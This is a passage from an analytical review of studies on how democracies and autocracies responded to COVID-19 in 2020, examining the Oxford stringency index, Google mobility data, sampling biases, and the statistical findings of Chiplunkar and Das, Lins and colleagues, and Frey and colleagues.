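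Hale and colleagues weighted the indicators equally for transparency, and urged researchers to select and weight them to suit their own questions. Selecting and weighting them is hard with data from early 2020 because most governments adopted several measures almost at once, leaving little variation for estimating the effect of each one.

### Announced rules and enforced rules

The index records official policy. If a government orders non-essential workplaces to close and many people go to work anyway, OxCGRT instructs coders to enter the order at its full level and mention the disobedience in a note. The same applies to stay-at-home orders and to unenforced quarantines for travellers. Arvonia, the invented country whose police could not patrol the outer districts, therefore keeps its score of 90.

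The gap between announcement and enforcement probably varies more with state capacity than with regime type, but the two are hard to separate because poor states are often autocracies or weak democracies. Suppose an autocracy and a democracy both score 80 on the stringency index, and movement falls by 30 percent in the autocracy and 45 percent in the democracy. The autocracy's citizens may trust their government less, the state may have fewer police, or its officials may have issued an order they never meant to carry out. Later researchers combined the index with mobility data in regressions, but these cannot distinguish the three explanations without further information, because the score is the same in each case.

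CoronaNet, another database, records whether each policy is mandatory or voluntary and who is supposed to enforce it, such as the national government or the army. This comes closer to measuring coercion, but it still describes what governments intended. The number of police checks or fines would be a more direct measure.

### How well the index has been validated

Hale and colleagues compared the stringency index with a score from item response theory, a method that educational testers use to estimate a student's ability from answers to separate questions. They treated the indicators as the questions and a government's overall strictness as the ability. The two scores had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Protective Policy Index (PPI) global dataset of origins and stringency* reports similar country-level correlations for the two versions of another index, 0.978 and 0.969.

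Both comparisons apply two formulas to the same set of codes. They are good evidence that a country's score depends little on whether the indicators are weighted equally or by these statistical methods, partly because governments tended to tighten all restrictions together. They cannot detect coding errors, because an error would affect both scores. Item response theory also weights an indicator by how closely it varies with the others, which may have little to do with how much the policy it measures restricts people's lives.

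CoronaNet is a harder test because its own coders gathered the data. Hale and colleagues compared its index with their government response index, which is broader than stringency because it also includes health and economic policies. The average correlation between the two indices was 0.85 over time within a country but only 0.275 across countries, so differences between countries on one index account for less than 8 percent of the variation on the other (0.275²).

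Hale and colleagues attribute the low correlation to CoronaNet's index, which scores governments relative to what others were doing at the time. The United States and Nigeria both closed primary schools in March 2020, but the United States closed them a few weeks earlier and scored one standard deviation higher. This explanation is plausible, and an absolute scale is better for comparing stringency. But a low correlation can't show which index is right, and the ranking of countries still lacks the independent support that the comparison gives to changes over time. Studies that use fixed effects to compare each country with itself therefore have a sounder basis than those that rank democracies and autocracies by their average stringency.

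The Oxford team checked its indices against Google's mobility data from 15 February to 9 October 2020, using fixed effects for countries and dates. Higher scores were associated with more time at home and fewer visits to shops, workplaces, stations and parks. The association per point was largest for the government response index and smallest for the stringency index. Some of that difference may arise because a one-point rise requires more policy change when the index averages 13 indicators instead of nine. Hale and colleagues also caution against interpreting single-digit changes in the index as meaningful, since they may come from a slight difference in geographic coverage.

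### Google's mobility reports

Google published its first mobility reports, covering 131 countries, on 2 April 2020, according to Malaysiakini. It continued publishing them until 15 October 2022. The reports give the percentage change in visits to five kinds of place (grocery shops and pharmacies, parks, transit stations, retail and recreation, and workplaces) and in time spent at home. The home figure varies less because it has less room to rise. Someone who normally spends 16 hours a day at home can add at most 8, an increase of 50 percent.

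Google's *Mobility Report CSV Documentation* defines the baseline for each day of the week as the median value in the five weeks from 3 January to 6 February 2020. If a town's workplaces had 9,000, 10,000, 10,000, 10,500 and 11,000 visitors on the five Mondays, the Monday baseline would be 10,000. Google publishes only the percentage change from the baseline, so a Monday in April with 4,000 visitors would appear as −60.

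The baseline is not adjusted for the seasons. January is winter in Norway and summer in Chile, so by April the weather alone would have increased park visits in Norway and reduced them in Chile. Google also acknowledges that COVID-19 had already reached some regions during the baseline weeks. If people there were already staying at home, the baseline is too low and the later fall in movement looks smaller than it was.

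Google's mobility data come from people who had switched on Location History, which is off by default. Google recommends against comparing changes between countries because location accuracy and the classification of places vary by region, but cross-national studies of compliance make these comparisons. Country fixed effects help with errors that stay constant, such as a baseline that is a few points too low. They do not help if people in the sample respond to restrictions differently from everyone else and the size of that difference varies between countries. The estimated interaction between restrictions and regime type would then reflect differences between the samples as well as any between regimes.

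### Missing countries and other sources

Google issued no mobility reports for China or Iran, where its services are blocked, Global News reported in April 2020. Google's first release left out at least 48 of the 179 countries that V-Dem classifies.

China is the most serious omission from Google's reports, because the early claim of an autocratic advantage rested on its lockdown. China blocks Google, and a state able to do that is also likely to be good at keeping people indoors, so the autocracies in the data are probably less controlling than the missing ones. Studies based on Google's reports may therefore underestimate how much movement the most repressive governments could prevent.

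Baidu, a Chinese search and mapping company, published indices of travel between and within Chinese cities. Researchers can use them to study China alone, but cannot easily add them to Google's table because the indices use a different unit. Google's baseline weeks also would not work for China, since they include both the Lunar New Year holiday and the closure of Wuhan.

MacRumors' *Apple Releases Apple Maps Mobility Data Trends Tool to Help Mitigate COVID-19* (2020) describes how Apple counted requests for driving, walking and transit directions in 63 countries or regions and compared them with requests on 13 January 2020. People don't usually ask for directions on a familiar commute, so the counts lean towards unfamiliar trips. Facebook, which China also blocks, gave location data to outside researchers early in the pandemic and later released daily figures on how much its users moved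 and how many stayed in one small area.

### Whose phones are in the sample

People who own smartphones are richer and more urban than those who don't, and the difference is large in poor countries. Suppose 85 percent of people own a smartphone in one country and 30 percent in another. During a lockdown, phone owners in both countries reduce their movement by 50 percent, while everyone else reduces it by 20 percent because they have less money and can't work from home. Phone data would show a 50 percent fall in both countries, but the true fall would be about 46 percent in the first and 29 percent in the second.

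*Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* warns of this error, noting that data which mainly cover men, city dwellers and the relatively wealthy can exaggerate the effect of a lockdown. Family members share phones, and owners lose power or turn off location tracking to save the battery. *Time-aggregated mobile phone mobility data are sufficient for modelling influenza spread* reports that 54 percent of Bangladesh's population subscribed to a mobile service in 2017 and that women there were 32 percent less likely than men to own a phone. *Disparities in mobile phone ownership reflect inequities in access to healthcare* (Blake, Hazel and colleagues, 2023) found that phone owners and non-owners in a highly mobile population in Namibia differed in how much they travelled in the first place.

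Rich countries have a milder version of the problem. According to *Relationship between GPS-based community mobility data and orthopedic trauma admissions*, more than 90 percent of Germans aged 14 to 59 use a smartphone, but only slightly more than half of those aged 70 and over do, and they are the group most at risk from the virus.

Some evidence suggests that the bias can be harmless. The Bangladesh paper cites research in Kenya in which travel estimates from phone data held up despite unequal phone ownership, and a study of Spain, Portugal and France in which commuting patterns from phone data agreed well with the census. But both concerned ordinary travel, and a sample that describes normal commuting accurately can still mislead about a lockdown if it leaves out the people who cannot afford to stop work.

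Autocracies are on average poorer than democracies, so unequal phone ownership should make their citizens look more compliant than they were. Leaving out China and Iran has the opposite effect, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Surveillance could also make people look more compliant, because those who expect the authorities to check phone records may leave their phones at home when they break the rules.

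*Mobile phone data analyses for public health research* recommends reweighting phone data with a census, so that groups with few phones count for more. Researchers cannot do this with Google's reports, which contain no information on users' age, sex or income. They can instead let the effect of stringency vary with average national income or smartphone ownership, but this corrects for differences between countries only to the extent that those national averages reflect who was in the sample.

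## Spring 2020 to 2021: the first studies of speed and stringency

Sebhatu and colleagues had studied OECD countries, so they mostly compared democracies with one another. By the summer of 2020, researchers had enough data to compare democracies with autocracies. They reached different answers, largely because they started counting at different moments and disagreed about which measures to include as a response.

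### Entrenched rights

In *Rights and Deaths*, Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020) studied four measures that curtail liberal rights to varying degrees: closing schools, banning public meetings, ordering a compulsory lockdown and shutting workplaces. They looked at how far the epidemic had progressed when each government acted. This matters because the virus reached countries weeks apart, so governments that acted on the same day could be facing very different outbreaks.

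Democracies reacted more slowly than autocracies, and the most solid democracies were particularly slow. Cheibub and colleagues concluded that governments find it hard to infringe entrenched rights. But many democracies took the same measures as autocracies once the threat of death became severe enough, so entrenched rights seem to have delayed restrictions more than prevented them.

The slowness of the most solid democracies is the best evidence for this explanation, since elections alone would have slowed new and old democracies alike. But solid democracies also tend to be rich and to receive many travellers, and the virus reached several of them before anyone outside Asia had seen how much harm it could cause. A government whose outbreak began in late March could learn from Italy's, and would probably have acted at an earlier stage whatever its political system. Testing also complicates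 any comparison based on confirmed cases, because a country that tests little will have few confirmed cases when it acts and will seem to have acted early.

Cheibub and colleagues also found that democracies differed greatly from one another, and they could not explain why. One possible reason is that accountability to voters can push leaders toward restrictions or away from them. *The value conflict between freedom and security* quotes Israel's finance minister, Moshe Kahlon, who expected a national inquiry after the pandemic and said that no one would want to explain to it "why there are Israeli corpses". The paper uses the remark to argue that elected politicians hesitate to restrict freedoms because they will have to answer for it, but the remark reads more naturally as a reason to impose restrictions quickly.

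### Before and after the first case

Chiplunkar and Das (2020), in *Political Institutions and Policy Responses During a Crisis*, followed 125 countries from 28 days before each country's first confirmed case to 49 days after it. They counted a country as a democracy if its 2018 Polity score was above zero, well below Polity's own threshold of +6. This gave them 93 democracies and 32 non-democracies. Ethiopia, where the ruling party had won 512 of the 547 seats in parliament, counted as a democracy with a score of +1, while Singapore, at −2, did not.

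They built two indices from the Oxford tracker, each running from 0 to 100. The containment index combines eight of the nine indicators in the stringency index, leaving out public information campaigns. The health index combines those campaigns with testing and contact tracing. Their basic equation, applied to weekly data, was

log(1 + index) = *a* + *b* × post + *c* × democracy + *d* × (democracy × post) + error,

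where "post" is 0 before a country's first case and 1 afterwards. The coefficient *c* is the gap between democracies and non-democracies before the first case, *d* is the change in that gap, and *c* + *d* is the gap afterwards. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Containment | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before the first case (*c*) | −0.33 (0.11) | −0.29 (0.18) |
| Change after the first case (*d*) | 0.36 (0.16) | 0.59 (0.20) |
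| *d* with country and calendar-week fixed effects | 0.23 (0.09) | 0.45 (0.14) |
| *d* with those effects and controls for country characteristics | 0.37 (0.11) | 0.48 (0.15) |
| *d* with those effects, only Polity scores above +5 or below −5 | −0.08 (0.13) | 0.52 (0.17) |

The index is in logarithms, so a gap of −0.33 means democracies scored about 28 percent lower before their first case. Afterwards the containment gap was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, and democracies scored about 35 percent higher on health policies. Week-by-week estimates show that democracies caught up within a week of their first case and did not fall behind again in the seven weeks the study covered. The journal version, *Political institutions and policy responses during a crisis* (Chiplunkar and Das, 2021), reported the same pattern.

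The early lead of the non-democracies was small in absolute terms. A week before the first case, the average containment score for all countries was 7.2 out of 100, so a gap of 28 percent comes to two or three points. Screening arriving travellers adds about three. Logarithms magnify differences between low scores, so a rise from 0 to 3 counts for twice as much as a rise from 40 to 80. The gap therefore shows that non-democracies, on average, took slightly more precautions before the virus arrived, not that they locked down first.

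Chiplunkar and Das also reran the analysis without the countries with Polity scores between −5 and +5, which left 79 democracies and 15 non-democracies. They described the results as robust, which is true for health policies, but the containment result disappeared as the estimate fell from 0.23 to −0.08. More than half of the original non-democracies fell in this middle range, so the finding that democracies caught up depends heavily on mixed regimes. The new estimate does not show whether the clear autocracies had no early lead or had one and kept it. The sample probably leaves out China, because the data begin on 1 January 2020 and China already had cases by then.

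Chiplunkar and Das's margins of error may also be too narrow. They had 1,463 weekly observations, but a country's policies in one week closely resemble those of the week before, and the standard errors do not seem to account for this.

### One pattern, several explanations

The pattern fits two theories equally well. One is that autocracies act early, because a ruler who faces few veto points can respond to a warning from abroad without waiting for an infection at home. The other is that democracies act on evidence. Restrictions put people out of work and may lose votes, so an elected leader waits for a case that justifies them and then moves fast. Both theories predict a gap before the first case that closes soon afterwards, so its size and timing cannot show which is right. Chiplunkar and Das's own explanation combines the two.

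To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know what each government was reacting to. If the non-democracies were responding to a real warning, those with the most travellers from infected countries should have tightened their rules most. The number of such travellers should have mattered less if these governments restricted people simply because their rulers risked little by doing so.

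The choice of starting point could also explain part of the pattern. Of the 152 countries for which Chiplunkar and Das had case data, 59 had not reported a case by 11 March, two days after Italy's national lockdown. A country that closed its schools on 16 March and confirmed its first case on 20 March would seem to have acted in advance, although its government already had the news from Italy. If non-democracies tended to confirm their first cases later, they would look more precautionary than they were.

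Calendar-week fixed effects address part of this problem by comparing countries in the same week. Adding them to a model that already had country fixed effects reduced the containment estimate by about a quarter, from 0.31 to 0.23. But the direct evidence that non-democracies were stricter is the gap before the first case, and that estimate comes only from the model without fixed effects. The more careful models, which include fixed effects, can estimate only how the gap changed.

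Fixed effects also cannot correct for infections that a government missed or hid. Chiplunkar and Das declined to judge how well the policies worked, partly because non-democracies may be better able to manipulate data on cases and deaths. The date of the first case may be unreliable for the same reason. A regime that tightened its borders while concealing its first infections would appear in these data to have acted unusually early.

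### Elections, the press and trust

Chiplunkar and Das then compared democracies with one another. They found no reliable difference between presidential and parliamentary systems. Leaders who had done well at the last election, or whose next election was further away, expanded health policies more after the first case, but their containment policies were no different. In their 2021 abstract, Chiplunkar and Das state more broadly that such leaders "impose more aggressive policies".

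Even the result for health policies is weaker than it looks. Countries whose governments had above-median electoral strength began with health scores about half as high as the others' and ended roughly level with them. On a logarithmic scale, a country that starts lower and finishes level must show a larger increase. For example, going from 1 to 49 counts as a rise of 3.2, while going from 4 to 49 counts as a rise of 2.3. The larger increase may mean that politically secure leaders responded more vigorously, or only that they started late.

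Other evidence on elections is mixed. Pulejo and Querubín, in a 2020 working paper, found milder lockdowns where an election was near or the leader could run again. Lins, Domingos and Rebouças (2020), in *Is Democracy Really the Best Medicine?*, found that holding an election in 2020 made no significant difference to how soon a country ordered people to stay at home. It is unclear from these results whether voters punish leaders more for deaths or for business closures.

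Press freedom had a clearer association with the level of restrictions. Democracies with above-median press freedom scored about 36 percent lower on containment than other democracies before their first case, and about 31 percent lower afterwards. On health policies they went from 43 percent lower to 15 percent higher. Chiplunkar and Das suggested that free media publicise the hardship of confinement, which restrains governments, and expose outbreaks and failures in testing, which pushes governments to act. This is plausible, but they did not measure what the media reported. Countries with a free press usually also have strong courts and civil liberties, so the softer containment rules could equally reflect the entrenched rights that Cheibub and colleagues emphasised.

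Greater trust in government among citizens was associated with larger increases in both kinds of policy, though the difference became clear only two weeks or more after the first case. Survey data were available for just 40 democracies. Chiplunkar and Das measured trust by multiplying people's confidence in political institutions by how far they thought the government should provide for everyone. Two countries with identical confidence in their institutions can therefore have scores that differ by a factor of two if people in one favour a much larger role for the state. The result may partly reflect support for an active government rather than trust in the existing one.

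### Time to a stay-at-home order

Lins and colleagues expected democracies and autocracies to act at about the same speed. They reasoned that elected leaders want to save lives before the next election but must overcome opposition, while autocrats have less reason to care but meet less resistance. They studied 78 democracies and 76 autocracies, as classified by V-Dem, up to 30 June 2020. They measured the time until the Oxford tracker recorded a stay-at-home order with exceptions for exercise, shopping and essential trips. They give the starting point sometimes as the first death and sometimes as the first case, but their worked example counts from the first case, which gives Brazil 69 days, from 26 February to 5 May.

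The difference between regimes was far from significant (*p* = 0.79). In a Cox model, autocracies were about 7 percent less likely to act on a given day, but this was not significant either. Lins and colleagues concluded that regimes do not differ in how they react.

That conclusion is too strong, because autocracies were slightly ahead at first, with their widest lead between 30 and 50 days, before democracies overtook them. The Cox model's single hazard ratio can hide such a crossover. Lins and colleagues tested whether the ratio stayed constant and narrowly failed to reject that it did (*p* = 0.07). They also suspected that autocracies would vary more than democracies, as Stasavage's historical argument implies, but they compared only how quickly the two groups acted, not the variation within each group.

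The choice of outcome also matters, because a government that closed schools and banned gatherings in its first week but never ordered people to stay at home counts as not having acted at all. Brazil's date comes from lockdowns that some state governors imposed in May, so it is a poor measure of how fast the national government acted. Lins and colleagues also excluded the five countries that had acted before the count began, including Venezuela and Libya. Five countries are too few to change the overall result much, but without them the study cannot test for action in advance, where Chiplunkar and Das had found autocracies ahead of democracies.

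Income was the only significant predictor, and richer countries were slower to order people to stay at home. Lins and colleagues dismissed the effect as practically zero because the hazard ratio was close to 1. If they measured income in single dollars, as seems likely, the ratio would be close to 1 even for a large effect. For instance, a ratio of 0.99998 per dollar compounds to 0.55 over a difference of $30,000, which would make the richer country just over half as likely to issue the order on a given day. Wealth is therefore a serious alternative to entrenched rights as an explanation for why solid democracies were slow.

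### Milder rules in stronger democracies

Dempere (2021), in *A recipe to control the first wave of COVID-19*, compared 156 countries over the first half of 2020 and found that the most democratic had the lowest average stringency scores but the shortest response times after an outbreak. They also carried out the most tests per person.

A government can be both mild and quick, which fits Chiplunkar and Das's finding that democracies responded rapidly once they had a case. It is harder to reconcile with Cheibub and colleagues' findings. The definition of a response probably matters a great deal. A government that starts with mild steps will look fast if any measure counts, but slow if only a lockdown does. Dempere listed the lack of agreed definitions among the study's limitations.

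Averaging over six months also mixes severity with duration. A country that spends 60 days at a stringency of 80 and 120 days at 20 averages 40. Another that spends 150 days at 50 and 30 days at 0 averages about 42. The second looks slightly stricter, although its rules were never as strict as the first country's at their peak. Democracies' low averages could come from milder rules, later starts or earlier reopening.

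In *Democracy in times of the pandemic*, Engler, Brunner and colleagues (2021) used measures closer to the theory about rights. They built two indices of how far pandemic policies in 34 European countries interfered with democratic principles during the first wave, covering limits on individual freedoms and the concentration of power. The countries varied widely, and the severity of the epidemic did not fully explain the differences. Governments were more reluctant to adopt restrictive policies where democratic principles were strongly protected in normal times.

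This supports Cheibub and colleagues' explanation among countries that are more alike than those in a worldwide sample. But differences between eastern and western Europe in hospital capacity, or in how much warning governments had, could be mistaken for an effect of democratic quality. Poland, Albania and Lithuania locked down within a week of Italy while their outbreaks were still small, whereas several older democracies in western Europe already had large ones.

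Plumper and Neumayer (2022), however, argued in *The politics of Covid-19 containment policies in Europe* that political factors, including civil liberties, checks on government and trust, had a negligible effect in the first wave. They used daily stringency data for 26 European democracies. Some of those factors helped to explain policy in the waves from autumn 2020 to spring 2021. This does not directly contradict Engler and colleagues, because a government can reach a high stringency score by closing schools and borders without concentrating power in the executive. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that Engler and colleagues' finding extends to stringency in general. It is also plausible that some political factors mattered more in the later waves, since governments had more time to argue about restrictions in October than in the panic of March.

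### The evidence at the end of 2021

By the end of 2021, there was fairly good evidence that the strongest democracies had imposed milder restrictions. Dempere found this worldwide, and Engler and colleagues found something similar in Europe. Both studies used the Oxford tracker, so their results are not fully independent. They also don't show a simple divide between democracies and autocracies. Chiplunkar and Das found no gap in containment after the first case when they used a low threshold for democracy. In *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of articles from the first two years of the pandemic, Sorsa and Kivikoski (2023) describe a study by Lundgren and colleagues in which weak, poorly prepared democracies were more likely to declare a state of emergency than either dictatorships or robust, better-prepared democracies. If the most drastic responses came from countries in the middle of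 the scale, an analysis that assumes a linear relationship between democracy and severity would miss this pattern.

There was much less agreement about speed, and Sorsa and Kivikoski called the findings mixed. They cite Chen and colleagues, who found that a country's democracy score did not predict how fast its government responded. Sebhatu and colleagues, however, had found that stronger democracies within the OECD responded more slowly. The best-supported claim in favor of autocracies was that they took slightly more precautions before confirming their first case, and even this depended on when they detected and reported it. Cheibub and colleagues' findings supported the broader claim that autocracies locked down faster, but Lins and colleagues' data on stay-at-home orders did not.

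No one had shown that regime type caused the differences. Rich democracies had more travellers, more testing and often earlier outbreaks, and statistical controls could only partly separate these from the effects of courts and elections. All these studies measured what governments ordered, not whether people obeyed. Carl Frey and colleagues at Oxford had begun using phone data to study compliance in 2020.

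## May 2020 to 2023: the finding that democracies got more from the same rules

In May 2020 the Oxford researchers Frey, Chen and Presidente (2020) combined the Oxford tracker with Google's phone data to find out whether autocracies had been better at keeping people at home. In *Democracy, Culture and Contagion* they reported that autocracies tightened their rules more as cases rose, but that the same tightening reduced movement there about 20 percent less than in democracies. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2023) reached the same conclusion in the journal version, *Disease and democracy*, with data from more than 130 countries.

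Their central measure is the effect per unit of stringency, the fall in mobility that goes with a one-point rise in the stringency index.

### The data and the two equations

The 2020 paper used mobility data for 111 countries from 15 February to 26 April. Frey and colleagues measured regime type with Freedom House's score from 0 to 100 and with a list of 38 authoritarian countries and territories from World Population Review, a statistics website. They counted every country not on the list as a democracy.

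The list omits Belarus, Egypt and Cambodia, and is half as long as the list of 76 autocracies that Lins and colleagues took from V-Dem. Some autocracies are therefore counted as democracies, which probably makes the difference between regimes look smaller than it was. China and Iran are on the list, but Google issued no reports for either, so they did not affect the results about movement.

The first equation relates stringency to cases:

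*S*ᵢₜ = *a*₁ + *b*₁ log *C*ᵢₜ + *c*₁ (log *C*ᵢₜ × *A*ᵢ) + controls + *u*ᵢ + *v*ₜ + error

The stringency *S* of country *i* on date *t* depends on the logarithm of its confirmed cases, *C*. The slope is *b*₁ in a democracy (*A* = 0) and *b*₁ + *c*₁ in an autocracy (*A* = 1). The term *u*ᵢ is the country fixed effect, and the date effect *v*ₜ accounts for anything that affected all countries on the same day.

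The second equation relates mobility to stringency:

*M*ᵢₘₜ = *a*₂ + *b*₂ *S*ᵢₜ + *c*₂ (*S*ᵢₜ × *A*ᵢ) + controls + *u*ᵢₘ + *v*ₜ + error

Here *M* is the percentage change in *m*, one of Google's six categories, such as visits to parks. Each category in each country has its own constant, so the regression compares visits to Norwegian parks only with visits to Norwegian parks at other times. As before, *c*₂ is the difference between the two kinds of regime.

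The controls let both slopes vary with national income per head, continent, latitude and experience of an earlier epidemic (more than 50 cases of SARS or MERS). The slope in the second equation can also vary with the size of the armed forces. The coefficients are for a stringency index that runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. Frey and colleagues clustered their standard errors by country to account for the similarity between a country's figures from one day to the next.

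### How strongly governments reacted to cases

In the first equation, the slope of stringency on log cases was 0.0715 in democracies and 0.0142 higher in autocracies (standard error of the difference 0.0054). Frey and colleagues interpreted this to mean that a doubling of cases raised stringency by 7 percent in democracies and by 17 percent more than that in autocracies.

Neither number is quite right. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, 0.0715 is the increase in a democracy's index when cases multiply by 2.7. A doubling of cases raises the index by about 5.0 points out of 100 in a democracy and 5.9 in an autocracy. The 17 percent is the difference between the two slopes, 0.0142, as a share of the autocratic slope, 0.0857, so it means that democracies reacted about 17 percent less strongly than autocracies. The difference is 20 percent of the democratic slope, so autocracies reacted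 about 20 percent more strongly than democracies. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 35 percent of the democratic slope.

The Freedom House version gives a result in the same direction. The slope fell by 0.0003 for each additional point of freedom, so a country that scored 90 reacted about a quarter less strongly than one that scored 20.

Frey and colleagues' estimate measures how far stringency rose as cases rose, because the country fixed effects remove each country's average level of stringency. It doesn't show which countries had stricter lockdowns, although they wrote in their introduction that, for a given number of infections, stringency was 17 percent higher in autocracies. Suppose an autocracy starts at a stringency of 10 and adds 6 points with every doubling of cases, while a democracy starts at 30 and adds 5. After ten doublings, from 1 case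 to about 1,000, the autocracy has reached 70 and the democracy 80. The autocracy reacted more strongly but had milder rules throughout. Dempere's comparison of average stringency is better evidence that autocracies were stricter.

Unreported cases are less of a problem here than in studies that count from the first case. If a government reports a constant tenth of its infections, the logarithm of reported cases is lower by the same amount every day, and the fixed effect absorbs the difference. Underreporting biases the slope only when the reported share changes. If an autocracy concealed more as its outbreak grew, its reported cases would rise too slowly and its government would seem to react more strongly than it did. The case variable also seems to be a running total, since it averages about 6,750 per country per day, far too many for new infections in early 2020. A running total cannot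 fall, so the equation is of little use for studying how governments responded when outbreaks receded.

Frey and colleagues also reported that autocracies relied more on contact tracing, a result that held with Freedom House scores but was not statistically significant with the list of autocracies. Countries that had experienced SARS or MERS did not tighten their rules significantly more or less than others as cases rose, but they expanded testing more. The researchers suggested that this testing was why South Korea had not needed a larger fall in movement.

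### How much movement fell

The second equation produced the paper's main result. Standard errors are in brackets, and the last column shows how much smaller the slope is for autocracies, as a share of the slope for democracies.

| Kind of movement | Slope in democracies | Difference in autocracies | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six categories | −48.15 (10.29) | +9.158 (4.384) | 19% |
| Non-essential: parks, retail and recreation | −73.58 (17.05) | +12.77 (5.924) | 17% |
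| Essential: workplaces, grocery shops and pharmacies | −54.61 (11.93) | +12.20 (6.295) | 22% |

A slope of −48.15 means that mobility falls by 0.48 percentage points for every point of stringency. In an autocracy the fall is 0.39 points (48.15 − 9.158 = 38.99). At a stringency of 70, with all the other interactions set to zero, the equation gives:

| | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.70 × −48.15 | 0.70 × −38.99 |
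| Change in mobility | −33.7 | −27.3 |
| Stringency needed for a fall of 33.7 | 70 | 86 |

The autocracy would need 16 more points of stringency to match what the democracy achieved at 70. No single indicator can add that many points to the Oxford index.

This comparison is only an illustration, because setting the other interactions to zero describes a country on the equator that has no armed forces and, unless the researchers rescaled income, earns one dollar per person. These choices affect the percentage but not the difference of 9.158. In a democracy with the average share of soldiers in its labour force (1.16 percent), the slope would be about −52.4 and the shortfall 17 percent. The difference is 22 percent when measured against −41.67, the average slope for all countries in a simpler model.

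Sampling error matters more. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 to 17.8, or from 1 to 37 percent of the democratic slope. The data are therefore compatible with either a very small or a very large difference between regimes. The estimate comes from 102 countries because nine of the 111 lacked data for the controls.

The Freedom House version is considerably stronger. Each additional point on the freedom score made the slope 0.265 more negative, an estimate four times its standard error. A country that scored 90 would have a slope of −57.9, and one that scored 20 would have a slope of −39.3, about a third weaker. At a stringency of 70, the falls would be 40.5 and 27.5. The continuous score uses differences within the democratic group as well as between the groups, so the result depends less on the small number of autocracies.

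Frey and colleagues found somewhat larger effects for non-essential travel in percentage points, but non-essential travel also responded more to restrictions everywhere. Proportionally, the autocratic shortfall was larger for essential trips, though that estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. The shortfall therefore reflects smaller cuts in travel to work and food shops as well as trips to parks and restaurants against the rules.

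### The problem of time spent at home

During a lockdown, time spent at home rises while the other five categories in Google's mobility data fall. Averaging all six without reversing the sign of the residential figure therefore cancels out part of the fall. In *Take me out*, a study of compliance in 120 countries, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio (2020) warn that averaging workplace and residential mobility may understate the impact of a lockdown.

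Frey and colleagues included time at home in their pooled data and do not mention reversing its sign. Their coefficients imply that they did not reverse it. In the simpler model without regime type, the slope averaged −41.67 across all six categories, −56.49 across the two non-essential ones and −48.93 across the two essential ones. The slopes for the remaining two categories, transit stations and time at home, must therefore add up to about −39.

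Fakir, Bharati and Abbas (2021) estimate those two categories separately in *Pandemic catch-22*, which covers 127 countries. On the same scale, their basic regressions give −81 for transit stations and +31 for time at home, a total of −50. If the sign for time at home were reversed, the total would be −112. The −39 implied by Frey and colleagues' results is much closer to −50.

Pooling therefore made lockdowns look weaker than they were, but it hardly changed the comparison between regimes. Averaging only the four categories of essential and non-essential trips gives a slope of −64.1 for democracies and −51.6 for autocracies, which is 19 percent shallower. At a stringency of 70, the fall becomes about 45 points in democracies and 36 in autocracies, instead of 34 and 27.

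### Soldiers, obedience and individualism

Frey and colleagues tested whether weak state capacity explained the shortfall in autocracies, using the armed forces' share of the labour force as a proxy. The shortfall remained after this adjustment. Each additional percentage point in the share was associated with a slope 3.6 points steeper, meaning that rules reduced movement more where the share was higher. The association was strong for non-essential trips but statistically insignificant for essential ones. The researchers suggested that police and soldiers are more likely to punish people for gathering in parks than for going to work.

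However, the size of a country's army is a poor measure of its administrative capacity. A country may have many soldiers because it is at war or because its rulers fear a revolt, and still be unable to pay wages to people who stay at home. Even after the adjustment, democracies may have got more from the same rules because their civil services were more competent.

Adjusting for army size may also exaggerate the shortfall. If autocracies have larger armies, and those armies help keep people at home, then coercion is one of the ways autocracy affects compliance. Frey and colleagues removed that advantage by comparing countries with armies of equal size. If the typical autocracy had one percentage point more of its workforce in uniform, for example, the overall difference without the adjustment would be about 5.5 instead of 9.2. All of their published estimates of the regime difference in mobility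 include the adjustment, but an estimate without it would have been at least as useful for judging whether autocracies were better obeyed.

Frey and colleagues then examined culture, using the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for individualism and an index of obedience they built from World Values Survey answers about obedience as a value for children, proper behaviour, family ties and religion. They expected people in individualistic societies to follow the rules less.

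The results weakly supported this. A country one standard deviation more individualistic had a slope 3.1 points weaker, out of about 53. Movement fell more sharply in countries that ranked higher on the obedience index. Both results were clearer for non-essential trips, and for movement as a whole they were significant only at the 10 percent level. The individualism results cover 81 countries and the obedience results only 43.

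The cultural regressions did not include regime type, and individualistic countries tend to be democracies. If democracy strengthens the response to rules and individualism weakens it, a regression that includes only one of them will understate the effect of the one it includes. The researchers also left out their geographic controls, because neighbouring countries have similar cultures and the controls would have absorbed the differences they wanted to study. The estimates may therefore reflect something other than culture that East Asian or Latin American countries have in common.

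In a 2020 column for VoxEU, an economics website, Frey and colleagues wrote that their correlations could not be interpreted as causal. They also called enforcement capacity and culture "more relevant variables" for explaining how countries had fared. They pointed out that South Korea and Taiwan shared China's strong state and collectivist culture but not its form of government.

Their own estimates do not support that ranking, at least for movement. A difference of one standard deviation in the Freedom House score changed the slope by about 8 points, compared with about 5 for the armed forces, 6 for obedience and 3 for individualism. The samples differ, so the order among the last three means little, but regime type does not look less important than the others.

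### What changed by 2023

The journal version covered more countries and extended the period to the peak of the first lockdowns, from March to May 2020. Chen and colleagues again found that autocracies imposed more stringent lockdowns and relied more on contact tracing, and that compliance was higher in democracies. Their abstract no longer includes the figure of 20 percent or any mention of obedience and collectivism, which were prominent in 2020.

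Social capital, the trust and shared norms that help people cooperate, replaces them as the explanation. *Autocratic regimes less effective than democracies in responding to Covid-19* (Spinks, 2023), a press release from the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that the researchers found social capital was about 30 percent higher in democracies and went with greater compliance. The 2020 paper had already suggested something similar, citing research by Xue and Koyama which found that political repression reduced social capital in imperial China.

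In 2020 the explanation was cultural: obedience and conformity, which an autocracy might encourage, helped people act together. By 2023 Chen and colleagues were explaining collective action by social capital, meaning attitudes they associated with democratic institutions.

They called their evidence on this point "suggestive", which is fair. Democracies had more social capital, and countries with more social capital complied more, but this does not prove that democracy raised compliance by building trust. Wealth could explain both associations, since rich countries tend to be more democratic, have more social capital and comply more. It is also unclear how large a 30 percent difference is. If it means that 26 percent of people trust strangers in one group of countries and 20 percent in the other, most people in both groups are distrustful. If it is a difference on an index with an arbitrary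 zero point, the percentage has no clear meaning.

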